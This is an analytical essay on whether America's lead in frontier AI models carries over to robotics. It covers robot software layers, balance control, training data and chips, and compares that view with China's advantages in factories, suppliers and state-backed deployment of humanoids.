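# Software leads, robotics and national advantage in AI

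## How robots learn and what building them takes

Embodied AI, also called physical AI, is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. The machine can be a factory arm, a wheeled cart, a drone, a car or a humanoid (a robot with a roughly human body plan, on legs or wheels). In *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment study of Chinese policy, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) distinguish it from older automation by its capabilities rather than its shape. An embodied AI system interprets sensor data, acts without a person choosing each step, and adapts when its surroundings change. They describe a spectrum with fuzzy boundaries and place existing robots at its lower end.

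Many strategists treat a lead in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose language or multimodal models at a given time, as a country's main advantage in AI. That lead may or may not carry over to robotics, because a robot needs such software but also motors, batteries, a factory to build it and someone with work for it to do. Judging whether it carries over requires some knowledge of how a robot turns an instruction into movement.

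### From a spoken instruction to a grasp

When someone tells a humanoid robot in a kitchen to pick up a cup, several pieces of software work together to carry out the command. *Introducing Helix 02*, a January 2026 post by the American humanoid maker Figure, gives a similar command as an example: "Go back to the top rack and pick up the cups".

The slowest is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Its makers train it on images and text from the internet, which teaches it to connect the word "cup" with the object on the rack. A robot has little use for a text answer, so engineers usually use the numbers that the VLM computes before producing one. In Figure's *Helix*, the 2025 predecessor, a VLM with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) condenses the image and the command into a single list of numbers and passes it on.

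An action model takes that string, a fresh camera image and the current joint positions, and computes where the arms, hands and torso should go. Most current designs produce an action chunk, a short run of future movements, rather than one movement at a time. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which the model starts from random noise and refines it over several passes into a usable sequence. The VLM and action model together form a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction into movements. "Robot model" is the wider term for any model trained specifically to control a robot.

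The model outputs only desired positions. A low-level controller compares them with the measured positions and drives the actuators, the units of motor, gearing and electronics that move each joint. On a legged robot, this layer also has to keep the robot upright when a reaching arm shifts its weight. In *CLIFT* (2026), for example, a Google VLA gives a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, target angles for its arms and hands and a speed and heading for its legs. A separately trained controller turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.

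The layers run at very different speeds. Figure reports that the VLM in Helix updates 7 to 9 times a second and the action model 200 times. Helix 02 adds a balance layer that updates 1,000 times a second. The humanoid in *Uni-VLaT* (2026) gets a new plan about 2.5 times a second and a new command 50 times a second, while its motor control runs 500 times a second.

| Layer | Its part in picking up the cup | Typical updates per second |
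|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | Which object the speaker means, and what to do with it | 2 to 10 |
| Action model | The next positions of arms, hands and body | 50 to 200 |
| Low-level controller | Commands to each joint, and balance | 500 to 1,000 |

### Why a large model cannot balance a robot

A standing robot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. *Koopman DCM* (Caron, 2026) sets out the standard simplified model, in which the robot's centre of mass accelerates horizontally at ω²(c − z). Here c is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, z is the point on the ground where the contact forces effectively act, and ω = √(g/h), where g is gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. The further the robot leans, the harder gravity pulls it over, so an uncorrected lean grows exponentially, by a factor of e^(ωt) after t seconds.

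With the centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the lean's growth rate, ω, is about 3.3 per second, so the lean multiplies by 2.7 every 0.3 seconds. Between corrections, it grows by a third of one percent if the controller acts 1,000 times a second and more than doubles if it acts four times a second. At one correction a second, the lean grows 27-fold and the robot falls. Real robots are not ideal pendulums, but Caron also estimated the rate directly from an hour of data on a two-legged wheeled robot and got 3.3 to 4.2 per second, depending on the training settings.

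Large models are too slow to compute a robot's movements one at a time. RT-2, Google's first VLA, had 55 billion parameters in its largest version and managed one to three updates a second from a remote computing cluster, according to Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Action chunks keep the joints moving between updates, but every movement in a chunk is based on a picture taken before the computation began. Wen and colleagues measured the effect of this delay on simulated arms working with targets that moved at ten centimetres a second. A delay of 100 milliseconds, in which the target travels one centimetre, cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74% on a more forgiving one.

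The usual remedy is to let the fast layers run without waiting for the slow one. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that enlarging the VLM from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters cut the control rate from 9.7 to 4.1 updates a second when everything ran in sequence. When the action model ran independently and reused the VLM's latest output, the rate stayed at 20 regardless of the VLM's size. Their real humanoid succeeded in 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials this way, compared with 16 of 24 with the sequential setup. That is a small sample, and the gains in simulation were only one to six percentage points.

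So a better language model goes into the top layer of a robot's software, which selects the object to fetch and the order of tasks. The layers beneath it are much smaller. The action model in Helix has 80 million parameters, and the balance layer in Helix 02 has 10 million. Even the top layer is a small fraction of the size of a frontier model, since Kadam and Parsa find that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters in all. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* works around this limit by pairing its VLA with a separate reasoning model that makes the long plans. Google DeepMind also offers a lighter VLA that runs on the robot itself.

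### Three ways to train a robot model

Imitation is the most direct method. A person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the model until, given the same image and instruction, it outputs the movement the person made. Collecting these recordings takes up both people's time and robots. Figure used about 500 hours of recordings for Helix. Kadam and Parsa give figures of about 10,000 hours for π0, a 2024 model from the American company Physical Intelligence, and 20,000 for the more recent LingBot-VLA. Ten thousand hours is about five years of one person's full-time work, not counting failed recordings. The method's known weakness is that errors compound. A small slip leaves the hand in a position that no demonstration covered, so the next movement is worse.

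Reinforcement learning, or trial and error, does not require anyone to demonstrate the motor commands. A simulated robot tries something, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Simulated falls do no damage, and thousands of copies can run at once. Figure trained the balance layer of Helix 02 in more than 200,000 parallel simulations to track over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. Engineers vary the simulated physics at random so that the controller does not depend on one simulator's quirks. Training SONIC, a similar controller described in Kadam and Parsa's survey, took 700 hours of motion recordings and 21,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running a hundred AI chips for about nine days.

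This work is an example of compute-intensive robotics, where a robot's abilities come mainly from training large models or running large simulations rather than from hand-written control programs. Figure says its balance layer replaced 109,504 lines of such code. But simulations may not match the real world closely enough. In *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, VerWey (2026) writes that until recently simulation produced robots ill-equipped for real settings. Some developers therefore let real robots practise too. Physical Intelligence used this method to more than double its robots' output and roughly halve their failures on the hardest of a set of chores that included folding laundry and making espresso. The practice took robot time and required experts to step in and correct mistakes.

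Robots can learn from video, and people have already filmed an enormous amount of grasping, pouring and folding. But a video of someone lifting a cup contains no motor commands for a robot to copy. One solution is to train a model to compress the change between two frames into a short code that stands in for the missing action, then use a smaller amount of robot data to teach it which commands match which codes. Another is to build on a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a scene. Developers take a video generator and train it to output the next frames and the robot's movements together.

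DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model of that second type, was trained on about 500 hours of robot data. Its developers report more than twice the average progress of leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks, but the model needed a 38-fold speed-up to reach seven updates a second. Learning from video therefore reduces the need for teleoperation but takes more computing power, and it still requires some robot data.

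Most serious projects combine imitation, simulation and video. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1, its openly released humanoid model, on human video, recordings from real humanoids, 780,000 simulated movement sequences and about 300,000 more generated by a video model. A country short of one type of data can partly substitute another, though nobody has established how much of one is needed to replace another. Cheap robots and patient operators matter most if imitation dominates, while chips matter more if simulation and video do.

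### What a country has to have

VerWey sorts the inputs into those for a robot's "brain", such as AI models, simulation software and chips, and those for its "body". For comparing countries it helps to separate out the data and to add what happens after the parts arrive, which gives six inputs:

- Models: the VLMs that robot developers start from, the robot models they build on them, and the researchers who can do both.
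- Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In practice this means access to large numbers of advanced AI chips.
- Physical data: teleoperated recordings, human motion, first-person video, and logs from robots at work.
- Parts, which VerWey groups into structure, actuation, power, computing and sensors. Financial analysts he cites think only a few humanoid parts still resist mass production, among them touch sensors and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push.
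- Assembly, in factories that can build robots in volume. No standard list of parts exists, so suppliers make small batches of many different products and earn thin margins.
- Users, the firms and households that put robots to work and put up with their failures.

Here, a software lead means having better frontier models than rival countries, and the computing power and researchers to keep them better. Such a lead provides models and training compute, but does not by itself supply the other inputs that robots need. Any input, from screws to advanced chips, can become a chokepoint if few suppliers make it and losing it would stop or slow a rival's production.

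Users belong on the list because robots at work produce data, the data helps improve the robots, and better robots are used more widely. People in the industry call this loop the deployment flywheel. VerWey describes a version that also includes investment and cheaper hardware, but says only that it holds "in theory".

### Which robots are in the count

Arguments about who is ahead often mix figures for different kinds of machines. An industrial robot is a factory machine, usually a fixed arm, that mostly repeats programmed movements. In VerWey's comparison, it has six or seven motors, mains power and little sensing beyond its own joints, while a humanoid has 20 to 30 motors or more, batteries, several cameras and a computer able to run AI models. Self-steering warehouse carts have two to four drive motors and a laser scanner.

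The definitions also differ. Most writers use statistics from the international robotics federation, which leave out drones and self-driving cars, while Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer count both as possible forms of embodied AI. The statistics do include welding arms that run a fixed program and contain no learned model. A human shape doesn't establish that a robot is embodied AI, since many humanoids, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer note, do little more than sit at a reception desk and wave. Installations of industrial robots are good evidence about a country's factories, engineers and demand for parts, but weak evidence about AI-controlled robots. Shipments of humanoids reveal little about how many do useful work unaided.

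### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the oldest reason to doubt that machines that reason well will also move well, in *Mind Children* (1988) and *The Universal Robot* (1991). He recalled that in the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to computers whose programs reasoned about as well as college freshmen. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had built machines that played chess at grandmaster level, but the only robotic device available for moving the pieces was complex and unreliable.

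Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it, which makes it seem harder than it is. He estimated that average computers in 1991 were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

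Moravec did not think the gap was permanent. He estimated that the whole brain performs ten trillion operations a second and expected computers to match it within fifty years. A single graphics card used to run today's robot models exceeds that figure several times over, yet VerWey still lists dexterous handling among the things humanoids find difficult. Computing speed was evidently not the only thing missing. The chess programs Moravec had in mind shared nothing with the robots, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) reuses the same network that learned from text and pictures. What the network learned from them could therefore help it control a robot, which was not possible when Moravec wrote. Experiments can measure how much it helps.

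In December 2026, the strongest AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. That lead may also give the United States a lead in robots, or the country with the data, parts, factories and users may not need the strongest models.

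## The case that software and computing power decide

Strategists who expect America's lead in AI models to bring a lead in robots rely, mostly without spelling it out, on four premises:

- The lead in frontier models is real and rests on computing power that rivals lack.
- The ability behind those models carries over to robots.
- Once the software works, a country can buy, copy or build the bodies.
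- Whoever owns the software captures most of the value and power that robots bring.

Few people argue for all four. Some start from computing power, some from AI systems that could do robotics research themselves, and some from who earned the money in smartphones. These arguments have different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### More chips, more workers

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, made the case for computing power in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He argued that a shortage of chips hurts a country when it wants to run AI across its whole economy. He expected Chinese developers to match American ones that year, because even a country with few AI chips can put enough of them into one flagship model. The best Chinese models are still some months behind, but his argument would hold even if they caught up.

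Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees", whose number depends on the chips available to run them. He put the American share of computing capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about six to one, although elsewhere in the commentary he gives a ratio of roughly ten. The extra employees would work in many fields, including drug discovery, AI research and industrial robotics, which is his only mention of robots. Presumably they could design parts, write control software and run simulations, but someone would still have to make the parts.

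Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cares more about who builds the most capable AI first. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if export controls kept those chips from China, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. Because AI can help make better AI, he thought "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

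Amodei does not discuss robots either, but he writes that if the two countries had equally good AI, China's "large industrial base" and its ability to direct talent and money to military uses could help it take a commanding lead in everything. So he accepts that industry would matter a great deal if the software were equal, which is one reason he wants to keep China's AI behind.

The software gap between countries depends on how each divides its chips. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%. But the American chips are split among many companies, and the group expects the leading one to hold 15 to 20% of the world total by 2026 or 2027. If China pooled most of its chips in one national project, that project would have 10%. The fivefold national advantage would then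 shrink to less than twofold between the leading projects. In the group's scenario, China lags by only three to six months, which is very little time to build a robot industry. An argument that relies on having the single best model therefore requires the lead to grow, as Amodei thinks it might, while Heim's argument depends only on a country's total computing power.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or roughly 2% of the country's GDP. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The same article says the United States has "the decisive advantage" if the outcome depends entirely on computing power and the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can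 do most intellectual work as well as people), but it describes China as pursuing something else.

People who hold the computing-power view tend to treat robotics as a later result of software and computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, for instance, divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and includes manufacturing and weapons among the applications that might become important in future. This is a reasonable way to sort the software, but it leaves out whether a country can apply a model to machines it does not make.

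### AI researchers that solve robotics

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he once accepted the common objection that slow progress in robotics would limit what AI could do in the world. He came to believe that "robot hardware is well on its way to being solved" and that the remaining problem is how to train the software. Language models could learn from the whole internet, but no similarly large collection of robot actions exists. Developers may get around this by building on existing models and training in simulation. If they fail, Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of AI systems, each at least as able as a human AI researcher, to find a training method that works.

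He allows for "a few years of delay". Someone has to solve the training problem, test the results on real machines and produce the first robots, before robots can build factories themselves. (Some writers call that last stage an industrial explosion.)

Aschenbrenner's claim concerns what future AI researchers will discover, so a vision-language-action model that drops cups in 2026 is not evidence against it. But the claim does require that their research spend little time waiting for the physical world. AI Futures Project estimates that a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as productive as the best humans, would speed up AI progress only 25 times, since experiments would still need chips. Robotics experiments also need robots, and trials on those run in real time.

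Suppose human researchers would need ten years to make general-purpose robots work, and a quarter of that time would go to physical tests that AI can't speed up. If AI does everything else 25 times faster, the other 7.5 years of work shrink to about four months, but the tests still take 2.5 years. The total is 2.8 years, in line with Aschenbrenner's estimate. If physical tests make up half of the work, the total is 5.2 years. No one knows the real share. Running many tests in parallel would shorten the testing period, but that requires a large supply of robots, so the country with more robot factories would have an advantage in the research too.

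A lead in research also has to last long enough to use. AI Futures Project writes that "algorithmic secrets are leaky", and gives this as the reason all the big AI companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. The discovery Aschenbrenner expects would be such a secret. Keeping chips from China would protect it less than it would protect a frontier model, because most current robot models are small enough to run on modest hardware. If the method reached China within a year, Chinese factories might put it into more robots than American ones could.

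The timing is also a problem for this case. AI Futures Project expects AI research to accelerate in 2027 and 2028. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he guessed what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, and that its economic effects would spread fast but "not infinitely fast". Allowing a few more years for robotics brings the date to around the early 2030s. By then, AI Futures Project thinks, China may be making significant numbers of its own advanced chips if America continues to enforce its export controls loosely. The group concedes that China will be in a strong position if the acceleration itself does not come until the 2030s.

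### The smartphone analogy

A more commercial argument concerns who will make money from robots rather than who will win the race to superhuman AI. Smartphones are the usual precedent. Apple designs its phones and their operating system and pays other companies to assemble them, mostly in China. For years it has earned most of the industry's profit while selling about a fifth of the phones. Google lets phone makers use its Android system for free and earns its money from advertising and app sales, while many Android phone makers earn thin margins. If the robot industry develops the same way, the robot's body will be like the handset and its AI model like the operating system, and the model's owner will collect a fee no matter who assembles the machine.

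Supplying software can give a country power as well as profit. In 2019, American restrictions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. The phones were otherwise as good as before, but Huawei's sales outside China fell steeply. A country whose companies supplied the software for the world's robots might have a similar hold over the companies that make them. Huawei responded by developing its own operating system.

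Android fits the argument better than Apple, which makes its profit by selling expensive hardware that it designs down to the chips, and so controls both hardware and software. But phone makers accepted Android because customers would not buy a phone without its apps, and robots have no comparable app store yet. NVIDIA already releases an open model for humanoid robots, which it can afford to do because it sells the chips. The profit could therefore go to whoever supplies the computing power rather than to the model's owner, which would still suit the United States.

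Chinese robot companies take a similar view of where the profit lies. Reuters interviewed founders and top executives at five of them for a report in November, The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). Gao Yang, a co-founder of the robot-model developer Spirit AI, told Reuters that "the brain is indeed the weakest link in the complete robotics stack". Competition has been lowering the price of robot bodies, and Dermot McGrath, a technology consultant in Shanghai, said robot makers had "concluded that the margin won't come from the hardware but from the brain".

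Investors seem to agree. According to the research firm ITjuzi, Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan in 322 deals in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. The total includes companies that make robots as well as specialists in robot software, so not all of it was invested in software.

Gao sells robot brains and has an obvious interest in calling them the scarce part, but his co-founder Han Fengtao held the same opinion before they had the company. In June 2023, while still chief technology officer of another robot company, Han published a 10,000-word essay blaming the industry's weak sales on robots' lack of intelligence, according to KrASIA's *This startup thinks large models will finally make robots useful*. American executives have made a similar argument. *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg,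 2026) reports that executives at a San Francisco conference dismissed backflips as a misleading sign of progress.

*China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026) reports that other Chinese executives, interviewed at a Shanghai conference in July, said they lacked not only a good enough brain for their robots but also the data to train one. One of them, Wang Xiaogang of Ace Robotics, added that too few robots were working in real settings to supply that data.

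All this supports the idea that software will be the profitable part of a robot, but it doesn't show that the software will be American. Reuters found American companies ahead in some advanced robot AI systems, but the Chinese firms are raising money to catch up. In AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), the head of one leading Chinese developer of robot brains predicts that humanoids will do most general-purpose tasks from spoken instructions as early as 2027, but won't be useful in the home until much later.

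### What American officials say

Officials in Washington often talk about leading in AI but rarely explain how that lead would extend to robots. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* quotes President Trump's order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and Vice President Vance's wish for American AI to remain "the gold standard worldwide". It also quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. These remarks imply that models and chips come first, but they are not claims about robots.

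The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the closest thing to an official statement of this view. In the introduction, the White House writes that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and promises the winner broad economic and military benefits. That is close to the premise about value and power, although an "ecosystem" could include factories. The White House also insists that America have the world's most powerful AI systems.

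The plan's comments on robots support the opposing case. The White House calls it "crucial" that America and its allies be "world-class manufacturers" of robots, drones and self-driving cars, which would matter little if robot bodies were easy to buy. It also writes that slow adoption, not necessarily a shortage of models, now holds AI back. The plan's priorities, however, favour computing power. Data centres, electricity and chips take up much of one of its three pillars, while manufacturing of this kind gets one of thirty sections and two recommended actions, which are to invest through existing federal programmes and to convene companies about supply problems in robotics and drones.

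Robotics has since become a higher policy priority. In December 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) relayed a Politico report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was "all in" on the industry and that the administration was considering an executive order. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the supply-chain discussions, held a robotics meeting in 2026 and afterwards wrote that supply chains needed strengthening. Such a policy assumes that software alone will not be enough.

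### What would refute each premise

If a developer with a small share of the world's chips trained the best model and stayed ahead for about a year, that would disprove the link between computing power and frontier models. It would not refute Heim's argument, which would fail if China closed the gap in total computing capacity or if America's extra capacity added little to its economic output. The gap may already be narrowing. In December 2025, the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and the Modern War Institute at West Point points out that 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters then relied mainly on chips of that generation. China also has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity and is adding capacity fifteen times as fast.

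The cleanest test of the claim that ability carries over to robots is an experiment that changes only the underlying language model and keeps the body, the robot data and the training method the same. If stronger models brought no improvement on unfamiliar tasks, that would be strong evidence against the claim, except in Aschenbrenner's version. Rankings are a rougher test. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reports that a Spirit AI model took first place in June on RoboArena, a test Nvidia helped to create that measures how well general robot models perform in the real world. The model scored 1,924, against 1,881 and 1,763 for two Nvidia models. None of the three came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the ranking does not show how well a robot model built on the strongest frontier models would do.

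Many robot developers may never use the leading closed models. In KrASIA's *Robotics will not get its "GPT moment" by following LLMs*, the chief scientist of the Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot says real robot data is too scarce for the large-scale training that produced language models. Many teams therefore start with existing open-source models and add teleoperated recordings. If everyone starts from the same free models, a lead in closed ones gives no advantage. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) already puts the United States ahead in software and China ahead in physical AI. If that split lasts several more years, it would be strong evidence against the premise that software and computing power decide.

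Buying robot bodies works today. Researchers have run a Google model on a Chinese Unitree humanoid, and in June Nvidia announced partnerships with Unitree and the Singaporean robot-hand maker Sharpa. The premise would fail if an American company with working software and willing customers could not get enough machines, or needed many years to replace Chinese parts. The Business Times' *Why it's nearly impossible to build a robot without China* (2026), published the same month, has the opposing view in its title. Wang told Chen that companies have to design a robot's hardware together with their methods of collecting data. If he is right, a company that changes its supplier of bodies may also have to collect much of its data again.

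The claim about profit will take longest to test, because the funding boom shows only what investors expect. The claim would be wrong if, once robots were widely used, most of the profit went to the makers of bodies and parts or to the firms that use the robots. That could happen if free robot models worked nearly as well as paid ones. Licence fees would be early evidence for the claim, particularly if robot makers kept paying them while the price of their own machines fell.

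## The case that factories and deployed robots decide

The opposing view is that companies learn to make good robots by building many of them and fixing the problems that arise when customers use them. If so, the country with the most suppliers, factories and willing customers will lead in robotics even if its AI models are somewhat worse. In *The Deployment Gap*, a 2026 article for the Wilson Center, Sunny Cheung accepts that the United States is strong in frontier models, chips, software and capital, but fears it will lose the robotics race because it has no system for moving robots from pilot projects into regular work.

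Under this argument, Chinese models can be worse than American ones as long as they are good enough for a robot to do some paid job, perhaps slowly and with a person nearby. The robot then improves as it works.

### From nearby suppliers to a growing lead

A company designing a humanoid changes its joints, hands and wiring many times, and each change means another small custom order. If motor, gear and battery makers are nearby, the company may be able to test the new part within days. Cheung argues that China's dense networks of suppliers lower costs and speed up redesign. Many of these suppliers can also sell to makers of cars, drones and factory arms, which helps pay for machinery that humanoid orders alone would not. Jeff Burnstein, head of the American automation trade group A3, told reporters in Beijing in August that many other countries lack this ready supply of components (Zhang,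 2026, *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist*). American companies can order from Chinese suppliers too, so this is a national advantage only to the extent that distance, tariffs or export bans hinder those orders.

Low prices let customers put up with less skilled robots. In a hypothetical example, a robot lasts five years and does half of one worker's job. If the worker costs $15,000 a year, the robot saves $7,500 a year, and a factory can pay up to $37,500 for it, ignoring maintenance. If the worker costs $60,000, the limit is $150,000. Low prices therefore matter more in China, where wages are lower, while American factories should be willing to buy sooner and pay more. They often don't, and Cheung's explanation is that manufacturers resist reorganising their plants around immature machines. As a result, robot startups get only small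 trials, which bring in too little money and data to improve the product.

Robots at work show engineers what breaks, and they also produce data, though how useful that data is remains an open question. The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, in *The Humanoid Robot Industry Enters Its "Internship"* (2026), describes humanoids that move steadily and precisely in the laboratory but stall or misread their surroundings when they meet dust, large temperature swings or uneven ground. A designer who finds out that a gearbox wears out after 2,000 hours has learned something valuable even if the robot's recordings are useless for training. Even with a better language model, someone still has to run the robot for 2,000 hours to find this out.

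But the benefits may not reach the robot maker. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer think the number and variety of Chinese factories give the country an edge in data, but they write that Chinese developers often struggle to get that data. Some industry leaders have asked the government to open datasets that its agencies and state-owned firms hold.

The argument's final step is that the gains compound. In Cheung's version of the deployment flywheel, each improvement also makes robots less risky for the next customer. But growth from such a loop can level off. Suppose 10% more robots at work lead, through better products, to another 5% in the next round, 2.5% in the one after, and so on. The total increase levels off at 20%. A lead keeps growing without leveling off only if each round adds at least as much as the one before, and Cheung doesn't estimate whether it does.

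In self-driving cars, Waymo succeeded before Tesla, which had the largest fleet. Waymo had hundreds of cars when it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By then Tesla had sold more than a million cars, most of them with cameras that could collect driving data.

### The world's largest stock of factory robots

China already uses far more industrial robots than any other country. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in September 2026, reports that Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, up from 295,000 and 54% the year before. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the electronics industry alone installed 96,400 of them. That is two and a half times as many as all American industries combined.

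The world's factories had 5 million robots in operation at the end of 2025. China had 2.03 million at the end of 2024, according to China Daily (2025). That was about 4.5 times Japan's stock, the second largest, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). In 2025 alone, China installed almost four-fifths as many robots as Japan had in total.

| Country | Installations, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2024 |
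|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | between 166 and 446 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |

China ranks lowest in the last column, which uses IFR figures reported by Hernández Dalas (2026) in *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR*. A density of 166 and a stock of 2.03 million robots imply that China has about 122 million factory workers. The United States has about 12.7 million. China installs nine times as many robots as the United States but has nearly ten times as many factory workers, so the two countries are adding robots at about the same rate per worker. Older articles often give China a density of 470, IFR's figure for 2023, which put it ahead of Germany and Japan. The number of robots has risen since then, so the drop must come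 from a different count of workers.

For the deployment argument, the total number of robots matters more than the number per worker, because gear and motor makers need many customers. But a large total does not by itself lead to robots that learn. Japan had the world's largest stock of industrial robots for decades, until China overtook it in the 2010s. Most of Japan's robots ran fixed programs, so having so many did not give it a lead in AI-controlled robots.

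Chinese brands supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, and their share slipped from 57% to 55%. Foreign brands supplied the rest, and their installations grew by 27%, almost twice as fast as those of Chinese brands. Foreign brands sold about four times as many robots in China as all brands sold in the United States, so they too have a strong reason to build near their Chinese customers.

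### How Beijing creates customers

China's older programmes dealt mainly with ordinary robots. In January 2023, seventeen government departments issued the "Robot+" plan, which aimed to double the number of robots per factory worker between 2020 and 2025 and to spread robots into farming, hospitals, elder care and other fields. Local governments carry out the plan, and Chongqing, for example, has its own version for 2024 to 2027. *Notice on Promoting 2026 "Robot+" Application Scenarios* (2026), which the city's economy and information commission circulated in April, lists uses for local districts and firms to take up.

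Newer policies focus on embodied AI. Cheung describes an "AI Plus Manufacturing" plan from January 2026, in which eight departments called for training grounds, pilot production facilities and early use in factories. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, names embodied AI as a new source of growth. Ministries and provinces use five-year plans to decide what to support, although the plans are not budgets.

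The largest sum that people quote, one trillion yuan (about $140 billion), is the target size of a national venture fund that the state planning agency announced in March 2025. The fund runs for twenty years, depends heavily on money from local governments and private investors, and supports quantum computing, hydrogen and other technologies as well as robots. Cheung cites a narrower Reuters estimate that the authorities had directed more than $20 billion towards humanoids and related technologies. Government purchases of humanoids and associated systems rose 45-fold, from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024, but the 2024 total was only about $30 million.

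Much of the support is local. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe a "pilot first, scale later" approach, dating back to the special economic zones of the 1980s, in which provinces try out policies before the national government adopts them. The city of Beijing concentrates on chips, Shanghai on parts, Guangdong and Zhejiang on complete humanoids, and Hubei on smart vehicles. City districts may also offer subsidies. In *Measures to Promote Embodied AI Innovation* (2026), Shanghai's Minhang District Economic Commission offers to pay up to 30% of the cost of developing core parts, capped at 30 million yuan, and the same share of companies' computing bills, capped at 5 million yuan a year.

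In June 2026, China's industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned firms went further and told local governments and state firms to provide workplaces for humanoids. Ten provinces and cities must choose at least 20 workplaces each, and participating central state firms at least ten each, according to China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*. At each workplace, the user forms a consortium with a robot maker and suppliers. The consortium sets measurable targets and agrees who will own the results. The user or an outside body then tests the robots' success rate, safety and cost. If the tests go well, the local government or state firm should install the same system at similar sites. Final reports were due on 30 November.

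The planning form for participants, *Real-World Training Work Plan for Humanoid Robots and Embodied AI (Template)*, includes an example of a suitable job. Workers at a battery factory plug test connectors carrying several hundred volts into finished battery packs, which are hard to handle with conventional automation because they come in so many models. The robot has to position the plug to within half a millimetre, take no more than 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. At that speed it would make 1,920 attempts in an eight-hour shift, and a 1% failure rate would leave about 19 failures for someone to deal with. The example plan uses ten such robots.

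English-language accounts differ on the campaign's target. Caixin Global's *China targets 10,000 humanoid robots in commercial use by end-2026* (2026) gives it as more than 10,000 robots in commercial use, while Cheung writes of capacity for "tens of thousands". China Policy's summary is closer to the Chinese text, in which the ministries ask for the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand, a softer target than having 10,000 at work. If each workplace used ten robots, as in the example, the minimum quotas for the ten provinces and cities would account for only 2,000. Reaching 10,000 would then depend heavily on how many of China's roughly one hundred central state firms took part.

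Wei Kai, head of AI research at the industry ministry's research institute, CAICT, expects orders for robots and their parts to rise first, followed by enough data to improve the models and a business that others can copy (Economic Information Daily, *Two Ministries Launch Real-World Training Campaign*, 2026). The first stage is the easiest for a government to bring about, but a state firm that takes ten robots because a ministry requires it has not shown that they are worth their price. The cost tests are meant to check whether they are. However, the ministries have promised to favour strong performers in future policies and projects, which gives local officials a reason to report success.

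### How American analysts judge the race

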